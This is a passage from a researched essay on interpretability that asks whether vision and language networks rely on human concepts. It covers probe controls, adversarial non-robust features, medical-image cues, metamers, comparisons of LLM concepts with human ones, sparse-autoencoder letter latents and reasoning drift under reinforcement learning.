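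*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, which makes the control an unusually simple memorisation task. Researchers now also design controls for specific alternative explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning still works when copied into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and the real probes still beat the controls in all 50 cases.

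The AlphaZero results hold up fairly well against this objection. The probes were linear, and the same kind of probe predicted Stockfish's evaluation very poorly early in the network's training, so the later improvement must have come from changes in the network.

The results also depend on the choice of example pictures, which is harder to control for. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the same methods to one network using two collections of labelled pictures. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of the 123 units it labelled. One unit was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. The researchers also trained vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was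 only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. A direction that separates examples of a concept is therefore not necessarily the direction the network uses for it.

Correlated concepts make this worse. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes entangled concept vectors, where the TCAV score for one concept includes the effect of another without the researchers realising it, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that ordinary probes have the same weakness. Suppose a network recognises zebras by some nameless property of their coats that most striped things share. "Striped" would get a high score, and the researchers would have no reason to look further. They would think they had explained the feature, which is arguably worse than missing it.

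One response is to use a longer list of concepts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many listed concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. Their explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so it is doubtful that the network recognised bathrooms by first recognising those things. Long lists are also harder for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture when they had 8 to consider, and 57% when they had 32.

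### How much of the accuracy a list accounts for

A researcher can find ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still be unable to account for the network's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score to measure what is missing. They reduce each activation to a few numbers that show how strongly each concept is present. A small second network turns those numbers back into an activation, and the rest of the original network produces an answer from it. The completeness score is

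η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy this procedure can reach, A_network is the original network's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts are enough to match the original accuracy.

A list of concepts can be almost finished and still have a low completeness score. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer depends on whether an odd or even number of independent concepts is present. If there are ten concepts and a researcher knows nine, those nine allow only a fifty-fifty guess at the model's answer, so the score is 0. Adding the tenth raises it to 1.

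A high score can also overstate what the concepts capture. Yeh and colleagues applied the measure to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts that their method found without labels reached a completeness of 0.97, equivalent to about 89% accuracy. Adding phrases typical of a concept to the reviews changed the network's average score in the expected direction, so the concepts did influence its answers. But the task has only two possible answers, so four concepts can be enough for it without covering much of what the network represents. The concept scores are also graded numbers, so they could leak additional information, as Mahinpei and colleagues' bottlenecks did.

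Completeness doesn't depend on whether people understand the concepts. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a set of concepts has a high completeness score but makes no sense to people, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. A supervised method can't return such a set because it starts with concepts people already recognise.

### Searching without a list

One alternative is to find concepts with an unsupervised method, which needs no labels. The AlphaZero researchers tried this because they knew their probes would overlook anything they had not listed. They approximated the activations at each layer as combinations of 36 recurring patterns, for a total of 720 across all layers. They could explain some of these, such as one in the third layer that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.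 Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for new concepts without a list.

Researchers can search for features without a list of concepts and still rely on one to interpret what they find. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that researchers did not know to look for, but it identifies concepts by natural-language descriptions and counts a feature as interpretable only if its values track the presence of a single concept. Allowing any concept that English can describe is a real improvement over a list of 1,197 words, but a latent that no description fits is still left unexplained. Researchers can at least study that latent, whereas a probe would never have found it.

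Unsupervised methods also miss concepts that researchers would have listed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with labelled attributes of birds and found that "purple underparts" had no latent of its own. Very few birds in the pictures had purple underparts, so the autoencoder had too few examples to learn from. An ornithologist would know to look for this attribute and could collect more examples to train a probe.

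A supervised probe needs labelled examples of a concept, and nobody can label examples of a rare feature without a name. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders to capture rare concepts in a particular domain, which ordinary autoencoders represent poorly. Someone still has to choose the domain, so both probes and specialised autoencoders could miss a rare feature in an area nobody thought to examine.

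## Do image networks rely on the same features as people?

People and networks can look at the same picture and answer the same question about it, so vision is the easiest place to compare them. Researchers don't need a list of concepts to search for pictures on which the two disagree. These searches have found patterns that networks use but people don't notice, and visible differences that don't affect networks.

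The most familiar disagreements between image networks and people are adversarial examples. An attacker alters the pixels of a dog photograph very slightly so that a network answers "cat", though people still see a dog. Many researchers regarded this as a malfunction caused by accidents of the training data or by the large number of pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that networks respond to real patterns in photographs that people can't see.

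### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over pictures. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

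E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. "Has pointed ears" is robust, because a slight change to the pixels cannot remove an ear. A faint pattern in the image's texture might also predict the class, but an attacker could easily reverse it.

To find out whether such features exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they chose a new class and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network put the picture in that class. They then labeled the picture with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on this set and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

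When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the new networks classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, networks classified 87.9% correctly after training on the altered set and 96.6% after training on the original data.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the new classes followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a "cat". A network that learned visible features from this set would call dogs cats and do worse than chance on the ordinary pictures. Accuracy on those pictures was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for the ImageNet photographs.

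In the random-label set, the tiny pixel changes were almost the only thing connecting a picture with its label. In the fixed-rule set, visible features also predicted the label, but relying on them could only lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The new networks still recognised ordinary photographs, so the patterns in the pixel changes must also occur in those photographs and go with the right classes there. Changes that exploited only a quirk of the first network would not have helped the new ones recognise real cats.

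The patterns help another network, as Schut and colleagues require of a concept. But they may not be single units, because the pixel changes could contain any number of separate features. The experiment shows that people don't notice the patterns, but it didn't test whether people could learn them with practice.

Networks of different designs also seem to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the altered pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

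### Real properties or artefacts?

Several research groups published replies in the online journal *Distill*. Gabriel Goh found that the random-label set still contained a little visible information about the new classes, but this information accounted for only a small amount of accuracy. The fixed-rule set is less open to this objection because its visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and networks trained on them did not classify well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have more than one cause.

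Recent work has not ruled out either explanation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those it calls bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the crowding described earlier, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Crowding in one network would not by itself explain why the altered pictures taught other networks to recognise ordinary pictures.

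The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), reports that even the sceptics among the *Distill* groups replicated the main result. He asks whether the features are real aspects of the world, and thinks some may be artefacts. Lens flare is an everyday example. A bright streak in a photograph is a reliable sign that a strong light was shining into the lens, but nothing in the scene has the shape of the streak. A non-robust feature might similarly come from how a camera, a file format or the network itself processes pictures of cats.

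High accuracy can't rule out that a feature is an artefact of how the pictures were taken or processed, since an artefact predicts well as long as the conditions that produce it stay the same. The test pictures in CIFAR-10 come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they would share most such artefacts. Pictures taken with other cameras and processed in other ways would make a better test. If a feature were an artefact, the network would still be using something that people don't notice, but it would not be a property of cats.

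### What robust training has and hasn't fixed

Developers can make a network rely less on non-robust features by training it on adversarial examples with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. If these features were the only important difference between networks and people, networks trained this way should respond to images much as people do.

Robust training has made progress but hasn't solved the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied 18 networks, one of which classified 71% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trained networks to cope with geometric masks over pictures. Their robustness carried over to masks with other structures but not to masks of other colours.

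Salvatore and colleagues also looked at all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident, repeated this many times, and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in:

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If all the variation lies along one direction, d is 1. CIFAR-10 pictures consist of 3,072 numbers. For photographs of a single class, d was about 10, while for the images that an ordinary network accepted it was about 3,060. The most robust networks brought it down to about 250. Most of the accepted images looked like noise to people, but in a few classes the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

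This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the figure for people includes only natural photographs, and people also recognise horses in drawings and in photographs covered in static. But people would not confidently call pure noise a horse.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust networks with people. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which a pair of robust classifiers disagreed. For example, one might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. The best of these classifiers correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under adversarial attack. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of 1,008 pictures.

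Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be close to 50%, since only one network in each pair could match any given answer. But a network that divided the categories where people do would have scored much higher than the others, and none did. The majority answer among the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so people weren't just guessing.

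Another 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks agreed with people no more often than the rest. The pictures were chosen to cause disagreement, so networks and people presumably agree more often on ordinary photographs.

### Sex in retinal photographs

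Networks have extracted information from unaltered medical images that specialists didn't know was there. Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to check for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks told men from women with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, both for 12,026 patients in Britain and for 999 in the United States. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

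To look for the cue, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that also mapped the areas of the image used for each prediction. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They suggest the cue is there but don't identify it, because the disc could differ between the sexes in size, colour or the vessels that cross it. The smaller networks were also less accurate and may have used different cues.

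The fovea, the centre of sharp vision, may also matter. In 2021, Korot, Pontikos and Liu reported that a network's accuracy was 85.4% on healthy eyes but 69.4% on eyes with foveal disease. However, diseased eyes could also differ from healthy ones in other ways.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used maps of a network's predictions to hypothesize specific differences between men's and women's retinas, then measured those differences in new photographs. An earlier version of the work, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, reports that men's retinas are slightly darker around the optic disc and that their blood vessels have more branches and nodes. Twenty-six ophthalmologists identified sex from the photographs at chance before the researchers taught them what to look for, and did better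 afterwards.

Researchers have named part of the cue, but probably only a small part. The averages for men and women differ by only 0.24 to 0.30 standard deviations on these three measurements. If the measurements were independent and followed a bell curve, combining all three would give an AUC of about 0.63, far below the networks' 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive.

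### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks can. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, and the networks still performed well on images from other hospitals.

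The researchers then tested possible explanations. In some tests, they gave a simple model the suspected cue without the image. In others, they gave a network degraded images or images without the cue.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 or less |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
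| X-rays with the brightest areas, mainly bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.94 |
| Training on a set with equal disease distribution | 0.75 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |

None of the suspected cues, alone or combined, came close to the networks' performance. The score dropped to 0.75 after the researchers equalised the distribution of diseases, which suggests that disease may contribute. But equalising a dataset usually means leaving patients out, and a smaller training set could also lower the score.

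The researchers also filtered the images. When they removed the large-scale structure and left only fine detail, the networks still performed well on pictures that radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays. When they removed the fine detail, performance fell substantially only once the pictures were badly degraded. Covering any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases the networks scored almost as well when shown only a single square.

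The results suggest that the models use a property of the whole image or many weak cues, since a cue in one bone or organ would not survive all these tests. The X-ray machine's settings could leave a trace of this kind. Gichoya and colleagues found that the result held for models trained on images from a single machine or hospital. This is evidence against differences in equipment as the explanation, but settings can still vary between patients on the same machine.

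Researchers could not name the cue that networks use to predict race from X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that predictions of race were less accurate from those videos than from X-rays and did not carry over well between institutions. The predictions from ultrasound seemed to rely on known differences between the groups of patients. That result can't be applied directly to X-rays, where such differences explained little.

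The X-ray cue might also consist of non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found such features in medical images and noted that they look like noise when isolated. Testing this explanation would require changing the X-rays adversarially, rather than filtering or blurring them.

### Images that only a network treats as equal

Besides using information that people miss, the networks discard information that people need. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* using metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same.

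Researchers showed a network a photograph and recorded its activations at one stage. They then took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels, without changing the network, until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. The resulting image is called a metamer of the photograph. Every later stage, including the one that gives the answer, also responded to it in nearly the same way. If the network discards only the information that people discard, a metamer of an elephant photograph should still look like an elephant to people.

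Participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised those made from early stages of the networks, but were close to chance on those made from the last stages, and many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, and two speech networks showed the same pattern with sounds. Late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise, so human labels can't be the cause.

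The researchers also tested a popular explanation for why networks differ from people, that they rely too much on texture and not enough on shape. Training that reduced this bias did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training helped, but late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than photographs.

Like people, other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers, and those they did recognise tended to be recognisable to people too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network. Networks of several designs, by contrast, appear to share non-robust features. A pattern that many networks learn independently is a better candidate for a concept than an insensitivity found in only one.

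Metamers may also make people look more different from networks than they are. Researchers can build a metamer for a network because they can read its activations, but they can't do the same with a person's brain. People might have similar blind spots that this method can't find. *MAME* begins to address this by using people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### Different cues or different concepts?

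Image networks organise pictures in familiar ways at a coarse level. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared the activation patterns of two ImageNet networks and found that cats were closer to dogs than to cars. With three categories, however, the expected pair would be closest one time in three by chance. Patterns were less consistent for rangoli, a South Asian decorative art that is not an ImageNet class. Ponde and colleagues relied on the similarities people would expect instead of collecting human judgements, so this is weak evidence that the networks agree with people.

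Much of the mismatch between networks and people in vision is in low-level cues. Both use the category "cat", but networks recognise cats partly by faint patterns that people don't see. The retinal differences named so far, such as "darker around the optic disc" or "more branches", are also simple enough for anyone to understand. They went unnoticed because they are small and vary a lot between individuals.

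However, low-level cues don't explain everything. Reznik and colleagues' participants mostly agreed with one another about what the pictures showed, and networks trained to resist tiny pixel changes still answered differently from them. These networks' "lion" category covers different images from the human one. This is a modest difference in concepts, because the two categories overlap on ordinary photographs and differ mainly on unusual images.

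None of these experiments has found a high-level visual category that networks use and people lack. They were poorly suited to finding one, because nearly all of them used networks trained on human categories and tested them with human labels. The X-ray cue is the strongest candidate among these cases for a feature with no human name, but no one has identified it, and it could equally be an unfamiliar property of the body or a setting on the machine.

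## Does training on human language give models human concepts?

Image networks get human concepts mainly from the labels on their training pictures. Language models learn from text, which expresses human concepts throughout. This is the main argument for expecting language models to use human concepts.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in existing text. If the tokens are t₁, t₂ and so on, training lowers the sum

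−Σ log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a guest in a story lies about his age, and that a later sentence begins "Nobody trusted". A model with some equivalent of the concept of lying can give the guest's name a higher probability than a model that only counts which words occur together. Text is full of such passages, so prediction rewards a model for learning the concepts that writers used.

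But the formula rewards any regularity that improves predictions, whether or not it matches a human concept or was intended by a writer. The regulars on an internet forum, for example, might each have their own mix of sentence lengths, comma habits and favourite words. A feature that tracked one of these mixes would help a model predict the next word, even if nobody had ever described the mix and the writer was unaware of it. Likewise, when texts contain sums, the formula rewards whatever features help with arithmetic.

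*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes that the pressure to compress and predict experience shapes concepts. In this theory, one mind can pass a concept to another with little explanation if they have had similar experiences. A few examples or a short description will usually explain what an avocado is, but explaining what a horse is to people who have never seen one requires describing its anatomy and behaviour. A model trained only on text shares our words but has never smelled or lifted anything. If Hu is right, it should match people best on concepts whose meaning comes mostly from words.

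### Which object is the odd one out?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared people and models without asking either to name a concept. In an earlier study, people had picked the odd one out of three everyday objects 4.7 million times, with the objects drawn from a set of 1,854. Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to two models that are now old. GPT-3.5 got written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 got pictures.

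They then worked backwards from the choices to the properties that might explain them. The method, which *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) sets out in detail, gives each object a list of numbers x, none of them negative. The predicted probability that k is the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose the objects are a hammer, a saw and a lemon. If the hammer and the saw both score high on one dimension, their dot product might be 3, while the dot product of each with the lemon is 0. The lemon would then be the odd one out with probability 0.91. A computer adjusts the scores until they predict the choices well, and a penalty keeps most scores at zero. Researchers then try to name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

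Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for people and 66 for each model. Of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 31 correlated strongly (above 0.4) with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. People's choices depended more on colour and shape than the models' did, and the human dimensions included ones for red, black and tubular things. Neither model had a dimension for red or black, even though Gemini was given the pictures. The models divided some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals, or for frozen treats and hot drinks. These are differences in emphasis, since people can also tell livestock from wild animals.

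The researchers could clearly explain 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's with a single label, compared with 62 of the human ones. Random representations produced no interpretable dimensions, so the researchers weren't just finding labels for anything they were shown. But the test was unlikely to reveal concepts foreign to humans, because every object in it has an ordinary name and the method can detect only properties that affect choices among such objects.

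Choices are also an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model. Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by the choices of Llama 3.1, an open model, with those in its activations, and the two correlated at only 0.55. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that the structure of people's concepts stayed much the same whether they listed properties, rated pairs or picked odd ones out, while GPT-3's changed with the task. Human-like answers on one task may therefore not reflect a stable set of human-like concepts.

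Comparisons that use activations directly also find a partial match. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that language models' representations matched people's judgements of which scenes are similar better than image classifiers' representations did. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models' representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices, but less well than is possible given how much people agree with each other.

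### Familiar categories, different details

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 40 models sort items into the same categories as people do and organise each category in the same way. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For each model, they used the k-means algorithm to group items whose activations were close together, then scored the groups against the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, a small early language model, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

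Agreement was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether "robin" was also closer to "bird" in the model. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models designed to generate text. But distance is a crude measure, and a model could represent typicality in some other way.

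Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models group things. They scored a set of groups C of the items X by

L = I(X; C) + β·D,

where lower is better. I is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is log₂8 − log₂4 = 1 bit, and for eight items in eight groups it is 3 bits. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β, which they set to 1, controls how much D counts. A few large groups make I small but D large, and many small groups do the reverse.

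The models' groups scored better than the human categories at every number of groups the researchers tried. The researchers conclude that models favour compression, while people keep less tidy categories that support flexible reasoning. But the models' groups came from k-means, which is designed to minimise D, applied to the model's own activations. People formed their categories without access to those activations, so the human categories were always likely to fit the activations less tightly. The result is good evidence that the two groupings differ, but it only weakly supports the researchers' explanation.

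Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested the effect of experience more directly. They compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by people. The ratings covered general qualities such as how exciting a word is, the senses ("how much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?") and movement. They tested whether each model differed from a person more than one person differs from another. For GPT-4, they found no evidence of this on any of the seven general dimensions, on four of the six sensory ones and on two of the five for movement. The other three models did worse. Models trained on pictures as well as text were closer to people on visual dimensions.

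This roughly matches what Hu's theory predicts, though text carries more sensory information than one might expect. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* cites work in which researchers recovered colours' positions in colour space from the activations of models given only colour words.

Rating tasks specify which property a model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also looked at what models produce when no property is specified. They gave 293 abstract nouns to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. They sorted the responses into physical experience, feelings and inner states, social content, and word associations, and measured how well the mix for each word matched the human mix. No model's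 correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Their responses were also more like one another's than like people's, and larger models were not reliably better.

The gap was much smaller when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion and touch. The best correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. In the Gemma models, the researchers found latents that tracked some of these dimensions, and steering with them produced more responses of the matching kind. So the models can apply these human distinctions when asked, but don't rely on them as people do when not asked.

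A concept can also be hard to find in the overall arrangement of activations. Ponde and colleagues divided the distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within each group, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was 1.41 for computer science and Shakespeare but only 1.01 for hate speech and other tweets. The model may still have a concept of hate speech. They averaged the activations over each whole sentence, and a single direction among 2,880 could separate the tweets while barely affecting the distance. People also disagree about which tweets are hate speech.

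### A near miss with the alphabet

The letter study mentioned at the beginning, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, shows how a feature can look like a human concept without being one. First letters make a good test because nobody disputes which words begin with b. But a language model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly.

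The researchers gave the model Gemma-2-2B each of the 168,964 tokens in its vocabulary that consist only of English letters. They put two examples in the style of "tartan has the first letter: T" before each token. They recorded the token's activation after layer 12 and ran it through each of the 36 sparse autoencoders. For each letter, they took the latents active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They counted that latent as an approximate match if at least 70% of the tokens it was active on began with the letter.

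Only 5% of the 936 pairs met this standard, and no latent matched its letter exactly. In the most common case, the latent covered about 97% of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The latent for b, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The method of choosing latents doesn't explain the low share of approximate matches, which was still 5% when the researchers instead took the latent that fitted each letter best overall.

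The usual way of scoring labels didn't reveal the problem. The researchers showed Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, 30 tokens that activated a latent and 30 that didn't, and asked it for a short rule. The rule for the b latent scored 0.93 on new tokens, which would normally count as excellent, but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

The difference comes from the mix of tokens in the test. The score on the whole vocabulary, F1, combines precision (the share of tokens accepted by the rule that activate the latent) with recall (the share of the latent's tokens that the rule accepts). Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 tokens out of 100,000, and a rule accepts 90% of those and 1% of the rest. In a test with 100 tokens that activate the latent and 100 that don't, the rule wrongly accepts one token and its F1 is 0.94. Across the whole vocabulary, it wrongly accepts 990 tokens and correctly accepts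 only 900, so its F1 falls to 0.62. The letter study's test also used fixed numbers of tokens from each group, which made overly broad rules look accurate.

Another common-sense check, whether the latent covered any other letter, was also a misleading test of whether it was specific to its own. The latent covered no other letter in 570 of the 936 pairs, but in only 50 of those did at least 70% of its tokens begin with its own letter. "The letter near the start" roughly describes the broad latents, but none of the simple descriptions the researchers tried fitted them well. Typical scores on the whole vocabulary were between 0.55 and 0.65, and the rules written by Claude did no better.

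However, the mismatch may come more from the autoencoders than from Gemma. A linear probe trained on the same activations identified the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time, so the activations contain the human distinction quite clearly, even though the autoencoders divide them slightly differently. The study is better evidence that labelling latents is risky than that Gemma has non-human categories for letters.

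Some latents in the same autoencoders came closer to human concepts. The latents for Reuters and CNN fell within a broader latent for news media. Among such pairs in which the broader latent was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% passed a test of whether the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one. But the latents for weekdays often fell outside the latent for "time".

Features shared across languages would be particularly good evidence for human concepts, since translations usually share a meaning but not a spelling. The study found latents that covered a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". This is suggestive, but all three words begin with h, so their spelling may partly explain the grouping. The letter latents were less consistent across languages. The b latent missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", whose first letter Gemma represents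 only weakly.

### When training moves past imitation

Many recent models are further trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. If a paragraph of clear English and a paragraph of near-gibberish lead to the right answer equally often, they get the same reward. Imitation, by contrast, penalises a model whenever it gives a low probability to the words a person wrote.

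Researchers have seen models' written reasoning become strange under this training, with non-standard and apparently nonsensical uses of words. They call this language drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning of this kind permits unlimited drift, while training on example answers does not. The proof doesn't show that drift must happen, and in their experiments it arose specifically on new kinds of reasoning task that required behaviour the original model did not already have. They also prove that developers cannot limit drift without limiting the model's expected reward. If this holds in practice, keeping a model's reasoning readable will somewhat reduce its performance on the hardest problems.

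A model that uses odd wording may still be using an ordinary concept. For example, a model might keep writing "lantern" in its reasoning where a person would write "check that step again". If researchers can replace "lantern" with the English phrase everywhere and the model still gets the same answers, it has only invented slang. If they can delete the word without effect, it may be a leftover from training. A nonhuman concept becomes a serious possibility only if deleting the word makes the answers worse and no paraphrase they try restores them. Even then, the researchers might not have found the right paraphrase.

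A model may produce ordinary wording from unfamiliar features. For example, it might write "this payment looks suspicious" because of a combination of amounts and timings that no investigator has considered. A reader would understand the sentence but couldn't tell from it what the model had detected.

Activations provide some evidence on whether reinforcement learning changes a model's concepts as well as its wording. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared the open model Tulu-3 at successive stages of training. Its concepts changed most when developers first fine-tuned it on example answers. The later reinforcement learning stage mostly preserved the concepts in the model's last layers, which suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model without replacing its concepts. But Tulu-3's training may have included few unfamiliar tasks like those on which Sullivan and Koller found drift,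 and comparing overall similarity could miss a small number of new concepts. A more direct test would compare a model's activations before and after its wording drifts.

### What language training guarantees

A capable model that has learned to predict human text can almost certainly use human concepts, at least where the text depends on them. A model that could not tell a lie from a mistake, or a bird from a piece of furniture, would make many avoidable errors. It is less certain that a model can use concepts that depend on having a body.

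Training on human language doesn't require a model to use only human concepts. The model can also form others that improve its predictions, and it can learn a human distinction without relying on it. This makes a model's explanations of its answers hard to interpret. People write explanations in human terms, so a model trained on their text will tend to do the same, whatever features produced its answer.

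## Why do some features in language models resist a label?

A model's own explanations may not reflect the features behind its answers, so researchers have to study the network itself to find out what an unlabelled feature does. In the cases they have solved, the feature was usually fairly simple. The standard labelling method failed because it looks for something shared by the texts that activate a feature, and often those texts had nothing obvious in common.

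### Numbers on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the correct output is 17. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

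The network represented each number a by its position on several circles:

cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113.

The whole number k sets how far the position moves round the circle when a increases by one. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each circle works like a dial with one hand. On the dial for k = 35, adding one turns the hand by 360 × 35/113, or about 111.5 degrees. The number 70 therefore puts the hand at 245.3 degrees (after whole turns are subtracted), and 60 puts it at 210.3 degrees. The network combines the two rotations with a formula from school trigonometry,

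cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

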